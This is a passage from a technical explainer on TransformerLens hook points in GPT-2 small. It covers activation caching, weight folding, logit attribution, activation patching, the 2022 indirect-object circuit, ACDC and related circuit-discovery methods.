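The demo notebook's replacement example is the first-layer edit described earlier, which raised the loss to 5.453. The text refers to head 7, but the code removes head 8. This kind of mistake is possible even with named hook points because one hook point carries all 12 heads.

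The result also varies between copies of the notebook. In an older copy, the same edit to the same sentence raises the loss only to 4.117. Neither copy includes an explanation for the difference, so anyone comparing ablation results should record the library version.

### The full list for one GPT-2 block

In a default run of GPT-2 small, each block has 17 active hook points. The table lists them in order, where B is the number of prompts and P is the number of positions. Activations are row vectors, as in the library's code, and the equations are for a model loaded with LayerNorm folding, the TransformerLens default.

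| Name after `blocks.0.` | Equation | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_resid_pre` | x₀ = the stream entering the block | [B, P, 768] |
| `ln1.hook_scale` | s₁ = standard deviation of x₀ | [B, P, 1] |
| `ln1.hook_normalized` | n₁ = (x₀ − mean of x₀) / s₁ | [B, P, 768] |
| `attn.hook_q` | q = n₁ W_Q + b_Q | [B, P, 12, 64] |
| `attn.hook_k` | k = n₁ W_K + b_K | [B, P, 12, 64] |
| `attn.hook_v` | v = n₁ W_V + b_V | [B, P, 12, 64] |
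| `attn.hook_attn_scores` | S(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √64, or −∞ if j > i | [B, 12, P, P] |
| `attn.hook_pattern` | A = softmax of each row of S | [B, 12, P, P] |
| `attn.hook_z` | zᵢ = Σⱼ A(i, j) vⱼ | [B, P, 12, 64] |
| `hook_attn_out` | a = sum over heads of z W_O, plus b_O | [B, P, 768] |
| `hook_resid_mid` | x₁ = x₀ + a | [B, P, 768] |
| `ln2.hook_scale` | s₂ = standard deviation of x₁ | [B, P, 1] |
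| `ln2.hook_normalized` | n₂ = (x₁ − mean of x₁) / s₂ | [B, P, 768] |
| `mlp.hook_pre` | u = n₂ W_in + b_in | [B, P, 3072] |
| `mlp.hook_post` | g = GELU(u) | [B, P, 3072] |
| `hook_mlp_out` | m = g W_out + b_out | [B, P, 768] |
| `hook_resid_post` | x₂ = x₁ + m | [B, P, 768] |

Four more hook points lie outside the blocks: `hook_embed` and `hook_pos_embed` for the token and position vectors, and `ln_final.hook_scale` and `ln_final.hook_normalized` for the last LayerNorm. The total is 17 × 12 + 4 = 208.

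P can be one larger than a researcher expects because TransformerLens puts a special token at the start of the prompt by default. The notebook's test prompt, "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", has nine tokens but produces ten positions. "Hello world" has three positions, and "Hello" is at position 1.

The two `ln1` hook points run three times each in the notebook's printout because the block normalizes the inputs to the queries, keys and values separately. A hook function that summed values at `ln1` would count each one three times.

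Default loading also shifts the weights so that everything written to the residual stream has a mean of zero. This doesn't affect predictions, because LayerNorm removes the mean anyway, but the values at `hook_resid_pre` can differ from those at the same point in Hugging Face's GPT-2.

The list varies slightly between models. Models with rotary position encoding also have `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`, which hold the queries and keys after rotation. A researcher can recompute GPT-2's attention scores from `hook_q` and `hook_k`, but needs the rotated versions for a rotary model. In TransformerLens's attention code, if a model also normalizes its queries and keys, `hook_q` and `hook_k` hold the values from before normalization.

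### Names that are easy to confuse

**The residual stream.** The endings `pre`, `mid` and `post` mean before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 2.0 at `hook_resid_pre`. If attention adds 0.5, the coordinate is 2.5 at `hook_resid_mid`, and if the MLP then adds −1.0, it is 1.5 at `hook_resid_post`. The next block starts from the same 1.5, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` and `blocks.1.hook_resid_pre` hold equal tensors in an unmodified run. GPT-2 small thus has 36 names for 25 different states of the stream. (The 2026 versions of the library call a block's first and last states `hook_in` and `hook_out`.)

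`hook_attn_scores` gives access to the attention scores before the softmax, and `hook_pattern` to the attention weights after it. In the earlier "Hello world" example, scores of 1 and 3 gave weights of 0.12 and 0.88. Setting the second weight to zero at `hook_pattern` leaves 0.12 and 0, which add up to only 0.12. Setting the second score to −∞ at `hook_attn_scores` instead gives weights of 1 and 0, because the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. The choice of hook therefore depends on whether the researcher wants the head to attend less or to attend elsewhere.

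The −∞ entries for later positions also make the average of each head's grid of scores −∞, and subtracting one prompt's scores from another's gives "not a number" at those entries. With ten positions, they fill 45 of the 100 places in the grid.

The attention layer's output, `hook_attn_out`, is the sum of the 12 head results, each computed from one head's z, plus the bias b_O. The sum of the head results alone therefore differs from `hook_attn_out` by exactly this bias. Zeroing `hook_attn_out` removes the bias along with the head results, whereas zeroing z for every head removes only the head results.

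`mlp.hook_pre` holds the neurons' values before GELU, and `mlp.hook_post` holds them after it. Setting a neuron to zero has the same effect at either point, but setting it to its average at that point doesn't. If a neuron's value before GELU is −2 on one prompt and 2 on another, its average there is 0, which GELU leaves at 0. After GELU, the two values are about −0.05 and 1.95, with an average of 0.95. Despite the similar name, `hook_resid_pre` is a different tensor, with a quarter as many numbers per position.

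`hook_scale` holds the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, and `hook_normalized` holds the result of the division. `hook_scale` is not LayerNorm's learned scale, which is a weight. For a stream of only four numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, the scale would be about 2.24 and the normalized vector would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all four numbers doubled, the scale would double and the normalized vector would stay the same. A researcher can remove this effect by using a hook to hold the scale at its old value, so that the normalized vector doubles too.

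### Short names and filters

The function `get_act_name` turns a short name into a full one. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.components_utils module* describes it as "pretty hacky" and meant for quick experiments, though it always gives the same answer for the same input. In GPT-2 small, for example:

| Call | Full name |
|---|---|
| `get_act_name("v0")` | `blocks.0.attn.hook_v` |
| `get_act_name("resid_pre", 5)` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` |
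| `get_act_name("scale7ln2")` | `blocks.7.ln2.hook_scale` |
| `get_act_name("normalized", 10, "ln1")` | `blocks.10.ln1.hook_normalized` |
| `get_act_name("embed")` | `hook_embed` |

`get_act_name` treats the first digits in a string as the layer number. LayerNorm names need a third part because each block has two LayerNorms. Activation caches accept the same short forms. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) shows that a cache first looks for the exact name and, if there is no match, passes the input to `get_act_name`. `run_with_hooks` takes full names, so the notebook calls `get_act_name` before attaching a hook function.

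A researcher can select many hook points at once by supplying a filter, a function that takes a name and returns true or false. The induction test above used `name.endswith("pattern")`, which selects 12 hook points in GPT-2 small.

Filters match only the text of a name, so they can easily select too much. `name.endswith("pre")` matches both the residual stream and the MLP neurons. `name.startswith("blocks.1")` matches blocks 1, 10 and 11, and adding a final dot, as in `name.startswith("blocks.1.")`, limits the match to block 1. Printing the selected names before a long experiment is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

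### Hook points that are off by default

Some useful activations take extra memory, so TransformerLens computes them only on request. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformerConfig* lists the settings for head results and split inputs, and TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformerConfig.py* adds the one for the MLP input:

| Setting | Hook points in each block | Shape in GPT-2 small |
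|---|---|---|
| `use_attn_result` | `attn.hook_result` | [B, P, 12, 768] |
| `use_split_qkv_input` | `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input`, `hook_v_input` | [B, P, 12, 768] each |
| `use_hook_mlp_in` | `hook_mlp_in` | [B, P, 768] |

The first setting makes the model calculate each head's result separately before adding them up. The `hook_result` module exists even when the setting is off, but no tensor passes through it then, so a hook function attached to it never runs. This is also why `hook_dict` has more than 208 entries.

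Split inputs give each head separate copies of the residual stream for its queries, keys and values. This lets a researcher test the composition scores from the 2021 paper by experiment. For example, if head 5 in layer 6 seems to build its keys from an earlier head's output, the researcher can subtract that output from `blocks.6.hook_k_input` for head 5 alone and see whether its attention changes. Subtracting the same vector at `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` would alter the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads, as well as the stream that later layers read.

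`hook_mlp_in` does the same for the MLP. An edit there changes only the MLP's input, while an edit at `hook_resid_mid` also changes the residual stream passed to later layers.

### Hooks that stay on by mistake

Hook points use PyTorch's hook system, so they share the problem of forgotten hooks. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* gives the example of someone who finds a bug in a hook function and adds a corrected version. The broken version is still there. In the following code, the user meant to remove head 4 but first removed head 3:

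```python
model.add_hook("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", zero_head_3)   # mistake
model.add_hook("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", zero_head_4)   # correction
```

Every later run lacks both heads. The program raises no error, and the result may look reasonable. Calling `model.reset_hooks()` between the two lines would have prevented this.

Beginners can easily run into this problem because some introductions use `add_hook`, including *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, a tutorial on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Garçon's examples instead pass the probes along with each run. `run_with_hooks` works similarly and removes the hooks afterwards. A `with model.hooks(...)` block also removes its hooks when it ends, but keeps them attached for every run inside the block.

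TransformerLens's reference page is slightly inconsistent about which hooks are removed during clean-up. It describes `run_with_hooks` as removing all hooks at the end, but `model.hooks` as removing only the ones it added. A researcher can keep a function in place after both by adding it with `is_permanent=True`. `reset_hooks` then removes it only if the user also sets `including_permanent=True`.

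Hook functions at the same hook point run in the order the user added them, and each receives the previous one's output. If one function zeroes a head and a second saves z, the saved z contains the zeros. Reversing the order saves the original z only if the saving function copies it, because an in-place edit would otherwise change the saved tensor too.

A gradient measures how much a small change in an activation would change the loss. PyTorch calculates gradients in a backward pass after the model has run, but `run_with_hooks` performs only the forward pass and by default removes the hooks before functions that act on gradients can run. According to the reference page, users should set `reset_hooks_end=False`, run the backward pass and then remove the hooks themselves. The gradient example in *The Hook System* omits this setting, so anyone copying it should check that the hook function runs.

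## Running a model with a cache: the standard workflow and its calculations

The usual starting point for a TransformerLens experiment is a single line that runs the model and saves its activations:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("Hello world")
```

This does the same work as four lines built from the hook functions on TransformerLens's reference page:

```python
saved, fwd_hooks, bwd_hooks = model.get_caching_hooks()
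with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=fwd_hooks, bwd_hooks=bwd_hooks):
    logits = model("Hello world")
cache = ActivationCache(saved, model)
```

The first line creates an empty dictionary and a list that pairs hook points with functions for saving their activations. The second line attaches the functions to the model, and the third runs the model once. Whenever the calculation reaches a hook point, the function there stores the tensor under the hook point's name and returns nothing, so the logits are the same as in an ordinary run. The `with` block removes the functions when it ends. The last line wraps the dictionary in an `ActivationCache` object.

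TransformerLens's main demo includes a toy network that squares its input, adds 3, squares the result and subtracts 4. For an input of 5, the dictionary stores 5 under `hook_in`, 25 under `layer1.hook_square`, 28 under `hook_mid`, 784 under `layer2.hook_square` and 780 under `hook_out`. For GPT-2 small, the dictionary has one entry for each of the 208 active hook points. The repeated `ln1` tensors add no extra entries, because each one overwrites the previous one under the same name.

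### What the cache object adds

`ActivationCache` looks up tensors by name like a dictionary, but it can also count layers from the end, so `cache["resid_post", -1]` returns the residual stream after the last block. `cache.stack_activation("pattern")` stacks the attention patterns from all 12 layers into one tensor.

The object also keeps a reference to the model, because many of its methods combine saved activations with weights. For example, `compute_head_results` multiplies each saved z by its head's output matrix. A researcher who forgot to turn on `use_attn_result` can therefore still get the head results without running the model again. Because of this reference, deleting the model doesn't free its memory while the cache exists, unless the user also sets `cache.model = None`.

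The methods assume a complete cache, so storing only some activations to save memory can break them. For instance, splitting the final residual stream into layer outputs requires `hook_attn_out` and `hook_mlp_out` from every block.

### Folding and centering the weights

The most useful methods trace a logit back to the parts of the model that produced it. They are easiest to apply when LayerNorm does as little as possible, so TransformerLens rewrites the weights on loading. A note in the library's documentation, *further comments*, breaks LayerNorm into four steps:

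1. x₁ = x₀ − mean of x₀
2. x₂ = x₁ / s, where s is the standard deviation
3. x₃ = x₂ times the learned scale w, coordinate by coordinate
4. x₄ = x₃ + b, the learned shift

Only the division in step 2 is nonlinear. A matrix multiplication always follows step 4, so steps 3 and 4 can merge into it. If the next layer has weights W and bias B, then

x₄ W + B = x₂ (diag(w) W) + (b W + B)

where diag(w) is a matrix with w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is LayerNorm folding. For example, suppose x₂ = (1, −1), w = (2, 0.5) and b = (0.1, 0.3), and the next layer has a single output with weights (3, 4) and bias 1. The original calculation turns x₂ into (2.1, −0.2) and gives 6.3 − 0.8 + 1 = 6.5. After folding, the weights are (6, 2) and the bias is 2.5, which gives 6 − 2 + 2.5 = 6.5 directly from x₂.

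Centering shifts everything written to the residual stream to have a mean of zero, so subtracting the mean in step 1 changes nothing.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes two further changes. The first centers the unembedding matrix so that the logits at each position average to zero. This doesn't change the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output the same. Without centering, a component that raised all 50,257 logits by 5 would look important despite having no effect on the prediction.

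The second change moves each head's value bias into the attention layer's output bias. The weights in each row of an attention pattern add up to one, so the value bias adds the same vector to z wherever the head attends and gives no information about what the head does with a particular text.

Folding also turns the shift in GPT-2's final LayerNorm into a bias on the logits, which the original model doesn't have. This bias largely reflects how common each token is. According to TransformerLens's main demo, it is 7.03 for a comma, 6.98 for " the" and −3.83 for " RandomRedditor". It is 2.90 for " John" and 1.60 for " Mary", so the bias alone makes " John" about 3.7 times as likely as " Mary".

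Many newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler normalization with no mean subtraction or shift, so for these models the library folds only the learned scale. The 2026 interface that runs a model's native implementation leaves all weights unprocessed by default. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* therefore tells users to turn on processing before the two analyses below. Raw weights would give wrong attributions, partly because the raw unembedding matrix doesn't include the final LayerNorm's learned scale.

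### Splitting a logit into contributions

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final stream is a sum. Write e for the token embedding, p for the position embedding, aₗ for the attention output of layer l and mₗ for its MLP output. For GPT-2 small,

x_final = e + p + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a₁₁ + m₁₁)

The method `decompose_resid` returns these 26 terms as one stacked tensor. `stack_head_results` returns all 144 head results. `get_full_resid_decomposition` also separates the 36,864 MLP neurons, which takes so much memory that it works only for small models or short inputs.

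After folding and centering, the logit of token t is

logit(t) = (x_final · uₜ) / s + bₜ

where uₜ is the token's column of the unembedding matrix, s is the saved value at `ln_final.hook_scale` and bₜ is the token's bias. Because x_final is a sum, the dot product splits into one number per term. A component c contributes (c · uₜ) / s. This calculation is direct logit attribution. To find what favors one token over another, a researcher uses the difference between the two columns:

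```python
stack, labels = cache.decompose_resid(pos_slice=-1, return_labels=True)
scores = cache.logit_attrs(stack, " Mary", " John", pos_slice=-1)
```

`pos_slice=-1` selects the last position, where the model predicts the next token. `logit_attrs` leaves out the bias, so the scores add up to the logit difference minus the difference in bias.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* applies the method to naming who receives something. Its eight prompts resemble "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the correct answer is " Mary". Each sentence appears twice, once with each person as the giver, which cancels the bias towards either name. On average, the correct name's logit is 3.552 higher than the other's. The dot product with the final residual stream also gives 3.552, confirming that the calculation accounts for the whole difference.

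Almost all of this difference comes from attention layers, as expected for a task that mainly involves moving a name. Layer 9 increases it the most, while layers 10 and 11 reduce it. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 strongly increase the difference, and head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 strongly reduce it. The saved attention patterns show that both pairs of heads attend from the last position to the correct name, so the first pair probably copies the name and the second probably suppresses it. Nanda doesn't know why the model has heads that make its answer worse.

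The position matters in this calculation, as a mistake in the library's own documentation illustrates. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* looks for the attention layer that contributes most to " road" after "Why did the chicken cross the", and gets layer 3. Its tensor of scores has ten components and seven positions, but the code takes the largest entry of the flattened tensor and treats its index, 5, as a component number. Entry 5 is in fact the first component, the token embedding, at the position of " cross". The code should have picked out the last position first:

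```python
labels[logit_attrs[:, 0, -1].argmax()]
```

### Two limits of direct logit attribution

Attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. Suppose a head in layer 5 detects that "John" appears twice, and a head in layer 9 uses this information to attend to "Mary". Attribution would give all the credit to the later head, and the earlier one could score zero even if it's essential, because the vector it writes doesn't itself point towards either name.

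The second limit comes from the scale s. Every component affects s, but the calculation keeps it at its saved value. Normalizing each component separately would be worse, since it would make a tiny contribution as large as a huge one. With s fixed, the contributions add up exactly to the logit (apart from the bias), but they don't exactly predict what would happen if a component were missing. Removing c also changes the scale to a new value s′, so the true direct effect is

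(c · u) / s + ((x_final − c) · u) × (1/s − 1/s′)

The first term is the attribution, and the second is the error from holding s fixed. Suppose a head contributes 2 to a total dot product of 20, and removing it lowers the scale from 10 to 9. Its attribution is 2/10 = 0.2. But the logit is 20/10 = 2 with the head and 18/9 = 2 without it, so the true direct effect is zero.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between attribution and direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). They then fine-tuned a version of the model in which a fixed number replaced LayerNorm's standard deviation. The gap was zero in that version and 58% in a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm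 still in place.

This is a large error for an approximation that *further comments* describes as mostly safe, although the note warns about circuits that make up a large part of the residual stream. The error may be smaller for logit differences, because it grows with the contribution of everything else in the stream, and much of that contribution is common to both tokens. In one of the demo's prompts, " Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and " John" 15.35, a difference of only 2.74. Baroni and colleagues tested single logits, so the size of the error for logit differences remains an open question.

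### Reading the stream at each layer

The logit lens applies the final LayerNorm and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier point, as if the model skipped the remaining layers. `accumulated_resid` returns the residual stream at the start of each block and after the last one, and can also include the point between attention and the MLP.

In the chicken example, a small eight-layer model starts with " road" at rank 4,442 out of 50,257 tokens, counting from zero. The rank improves to 78 by the start of the seventh block, worsens to 387 one block later and ends at 6. These ranks leave out the bias on the logits, so the final rank can differ from the token's rank in the model's actual output.

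TransformerLens's exploratory demo divides the stream at every layer by the saved final scale, so the change in logits from one layer to the next equals the direct logit attribution of whatever the model added in between. The 2026 version of `accumulated_resid` instead calculates a new scale at each layer when the user requests normalization up to the end of the model. This gives the logits that would result from skipping the later layers, but the changes between layers no longer equal the attributions. Without the bias, both methods give the same ranks, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order, though the probabilities can differ considerably.

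On the prompts about two people, the lens shows no preference for the correct name at the last position until layer 7. Most of the preference appears after the attention part of layer 9, and it then declines. The model could still have made progress in the early layers, since the relevant information may be at another position or in a form that only later layers can use.

### Removing a head

A cached value shows what the model computed but not whether the rest of the model used it. Attention patterns are especially easy to overinterpret. If a head attends to a full stop, it may be collecting a summary of the sentence that earlier layers stored there, or its output may make no difference. To test whether an activation affects the output, a researcher has to change it and run the model again.

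The simplest change is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. In the earlier example, zeroing one first-layer head's value vectors raised the loss on a single sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, so the typical (geometric mean) probability fell from e^−3.999, or 1.8%, to e^−5.453, or 0.4%.

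Unlike direct logit attribution, this result includes every indirect effect through the 11 later layers. It is strong evidence that the model relies on the head for this sentence, though one sentence can't show what the head does or how much it matters elsewhere. Zero may also be an unusual value for the head, in which case some of the damage comes from giving later layers an input that never occurred in training. Replacing an activation with its average over many texts reduces this problem. Baroni and colleagues did this when they tested individual neurons.

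### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different prompt, so the new value is one the model actually produces. It can also address a narrower question than ablation can. The main demo credits the technique to work by Kevin Meng and David Bau on how models recall facts. In the demo's example, the clean prompt is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and the corrupted prompt changes the second "Mary" to "John".

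The measure is the logit of " John" minus the logit of " Mary" at the last position. It is 4.276 on the clean prompt, where John is correct, and −2.738 on the corrupted prompt. The researcher saves the clean run in a cache, runs the corrupted prompt and copies in one piece of the clean residual stream along the way. The following formula then measures how much of the clean answer returns:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (patched + 2.738) / 7.014

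A patched logit difference of 0.769 would give a recovery of 0.5. Recovery can fall below 0 or rise above 1 if a patch moves the logit difference outside the range between the two original runs. The bias of 1.30 towards John is part of all three logit differences, so it cancels out.

The demo repeats this for every layer and position. In shortened form, the loop is:

```python
clean_logits, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_tokens)
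recovery = torch.zeros(12, 17)

def patch(resid, hook, position):
    resid[:, position, :] = clean_cache[hook.name][:, position, :]
    return resid

for layer in range(12):
    for position in range(17):
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(
            corrupted_tokens,
            fwd_hooks=[(f"blocks.{layer}.hook_resid_pre",
                        partial(patch, position=position))],
        )
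        recovery[layer, position] = (logit_diff(logits) + 2.738) / 7.014
```

TransformerLens passes a hook function only the tensor and the hook point, so `partial` sets the position in advance. The hook point's name is also the key to the clean cache, so one function works in every layer. The prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the positions won't match.

The loop runs the model 204 times, and a researcher can check the code against the runs whose results are predictable. The first ten positions hold the same tokens in both prompts. Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at these ten are also the same, and the 120 runs that patch them should give a recovery of zero. Patching the second name at the start of layer 0 turns the corrupted input into the clean one, so recovery there should be exactly 1.

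In the remaining results, only the position of the second name matters in the early layers. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the last position, where the model uses it to choose a name. This agrees with the blank logit lens before layer 7, because until then the information that separates the two prompts is mostly at a different position.

The exploratory demo finds the same movement across its eight prompts. It also patches the outputs of attention layers and MLPs separately, which needs only a different hook name. The library's patching module provides these loops as ready-made functions, which TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) lists.

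Patching can find only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, both sentences call for a name, so a head that recognizes this would have similar activations in both runs and show little or no recovery. Swapping "John and Mary" for "Mary and John" at the start would test other parts of the calculation. Patching one activation at a time also doesn't show how the parts that matter connect. Two heads can both have high recovery whether one feeds the other or each writes to the output separately.

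Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once. It multiplies the gradient of the logit difference at each activation by the change from the corrupted value to the clean one. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass instead of the 204 patched runs. `run_with_cache` can also save gradients with `incl_bwd=True`, but only when the model returns a single number, such as the loss. For a logit difference, researchers have to attach the backward hooks themselves.

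The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation, and it is known to be poor for the residual stream. To test whether LayerNorm causes the error, Baroni and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with their version without LayerNorm on 480 prompts about two people. The estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, which suggests that most of the error comes from other nonlinear parts of the model.

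## How the names entered experiments and papers, 2022 to 2026

The prompts about John and Mary in the TransformerLens demos belong to a task called indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The name reflects that the model has to identify the person who receives something. Their code used EasyTransformer. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

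### The sites behind the 2022 circuit

Ordinary activation patching changes everything that depends on the edited activation. Wang and colleagues wanted to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads, so they developed path patching. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 6 in layer 8 influences the queries of head 9 in layer 9. With hook points, the test takes three steps:

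1. Run the original prompt and a version with three unrelated names, saving every head's output from both.
2. Run the original prompt again, taking head 6's output from the second version and holding every other head at its original output. Save the query that head 9 in layer 9 now computes.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that query, and let everything after it respond normally.

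A large drop in the logit difference means the first head affects it through the second head's queries. The same test on keys and values covers the other two routes measured by the 2021 composition scores, but measures them in a running model.

These distinctions determined each head's role in the circuit. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the correct name to the output. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 alter the name movers' queries to steer their attention away from the repeated name. These four heads receive information through their values from earlier heads that detect the repetition. Two of the earlier heads are induction heads, whose keys depend on previous-token heads. A researcher who could patch only whole attention layers might have found the right layers but couldn't have separated these roles.

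When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But they found through a targeted search that it was still incomplete, since removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference.

The experiments also did not intervene on the MLPs, except in early tests. In those tests, removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. The published circuit therefore describes the attention heads' part in the task but not the MLPs'.

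### Head labels

Wang and colleagues write heads as two numbers, layer first, both counting from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. Other authors write L9H9, and in TransformerLens the same head is index 9 on the head axis of `blocks.9.attn.hook_z`. The dotted form is compact, but a spreadsheet that parses labels as numbers turns 8.10, one of the four heads that act on the name movers' queries, into 8.1, a different head.

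A head label also leaves out which activation the researcher changed. "Patching 9.9" could mean replacing the head's queries, attention pattern or z, which give different results. In the 2022 study, a node of the circuit is a head at a particular token position, so the label and hook name together don't fully identify a node.

These labels also appear in language models' answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the 2022 circuit, lists L5H8 and L6H9 as its standard induction heads and mentions TransformerLens tutorials. The answer wrongly credits the study to Anthropic. Testing an AI agent by asking it to rediscover a famous circuit is therefore risky, because the agent may reproduce the labels from its training data.

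### Circuits as graphs of named sites

Wang and colleagues searched for their circuit by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. Their code, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, builds on TransformerLens's `HookPoint` and `HookedTransformer`, according to its README.

ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are activations at chosen sites, and an edge joins two nodes if the first contributes to the second's input. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

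1. Run the model on corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Take a node and one of its incoming edges. Replace what the sender contributes along that edge with its corrupted value.
3. Measure how far the predicted probabilities have moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.
4. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, leave it out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
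5. Repeat for the other edges into that node, then move to earlier nodes.

For GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues report 32,923 edges. This number follows from their choice of sites. They gave each head separate query, key and value nodes, treated each MLP as one node and ignored token position. Layer l, counting from zero, can receive input from the embedding and from 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) in each earlier layer:

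| Edges | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Into queries, keys and values | 36 × (1 + 13l), summed over layers | 31,320 |
| Into MLPs | 13 + 13l, summed over layers | 1,014 |
| Into the final output | 1 + 12 × 13 | 157 |
| From queries, keys and values to their own head's output | 3 × 144 | 432 |
| Total | | 32,923 |

With one node per head, the total would be 11,611. Conmy and colleagues used this coarser graph for their main picture of the indirect-object circuit, and the run took eight minutes on one A100 GPU. Some larger experiments took several hours.

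ACDC found nine heads for this task, all among the 26 in the 2022 circuit. It missed heads 10.7 and 11.10, which work against the correct answer. A run with a much lower threshold recovered them, but it kept 443 edges and included heads that the original study hadn't found. In a second task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should choose a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all part of a circuit that other researchers had already found by hand.

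The choice of sites also limited what ACDC could find. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, head 1.4 does different jobs at two token positions. Heimersheim and Janiak had told the jobs apart by studying the model by hand and looking at each position separately. ACDC could not distinguish them because its graph had one node for the head's output at all positions. Conmy and colleagues combined the positions to save time, but separated them in another experiment.

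Software also limited which experiments researchers could run. Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed particular connections between heads but had no tool for editing them, so they tested the set of heads instead. Conmy and colleagues could test the connections directly. But when they ran ACDC on individual neurons in a tiny model, they used a different tool, rust_circuit, and noted that TransformerLens couldn't yet reproduce the experiment.

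ACDC's accuracy depends heavily on the settings. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a method separates edges in the known circuit from other edges, with 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing. On the number task, ACDC scored 0.853 when it used KL divergence and 0.461 when it used the task's own measure. Bau Lab's course page *Automatic Circuit Discovery* gives ACDC an overall score of 0.596, against 0.692 for an older method, subnetwork probing. The page attributes the ACDC paper's fame mainly to the idea that researchers can automate circuit discovery and check the results against known circuits.

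### Attribution patching and later methods

Conmy and colleagues also tested a gradient method that gives each component C the score

score(C) = | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C |

averaged over prompts, where x is the original prompt, x′ is the corrupted one and F is the measure of performance. Apart from the absolute value, this is attribution patching. They adapted it from a 2019 method for deciding which attention heads to remove from a network.

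The formula works in theory for any activation with a gradient, but Conmy and colleagues note that their code needs each component to be a PyTorch module. Hook points are already modules, so the code can apply the formula at each of them.

The same estimate works for an edge. The researcher multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. If the output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. For an edge from one head to another head's keys, the two values are at `attn.hook_result` and `hook_k_input`, both off by default in TransformerLens. *Edge Attribution Patching*, the code for a 2023 paper by Syed, Rager and Conmy, also builds on the library. The paper's main conclusion is its title, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. The gradient method also needs far less compute, since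 ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests.

Researchers have kept the graph but changed how they search it. In *MechRL* (2026), a reinforcement learning agent removes edges one at a time and earns a reward if the remaining circuit still behaves like the model. After training on twelve behaviors, the agent found circuits for new ones without a fresh search. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, cites more than six search methods, including a position-aware one that addresses the problem ACDC had with head 1.4.

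### Labels for sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations from one place in the model, and a label such as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` identifies where users should attach it. Without the label, someone might feed in the attention output instead. That tensor also has 768 numbers per position, so the program would run without an error and produce meaningless features.

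Because of centering, the same hook name can give different values in a processed model and an unprocessed one, so an autoencoder trained on one model's activations may reconstruct the other's poorly. A search for `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` alone can miss a suitable autoencoder labeled `blocks.7.hook_resid_post`, the other name for the same activation.

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, covers three kinds of site: the joined z vectors of a layer's heads, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the block. A transcoder, a related kind of network used for tracing circuits, is trained to imitate an MLP, so training one requires both the MLP's input and its output.

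TransformerLens once had its own class for running a model with autoencoders attached. Version 2.0 removed that class in favor of the one in SAELens, a separate library for sparse autoencoders.

The 2022 task is still used in this work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study when GPT-2 small gets indirect-object prompts wrong. The model answered 79.7% of the prompts correctly in that study. The task was chosen partly because its answer is a single token and earlier circuit research provides a basis for comparison. Both the task and the software therefore help explain why researchers still use GPT-2 small and its head labels.

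### Tools that copy the names

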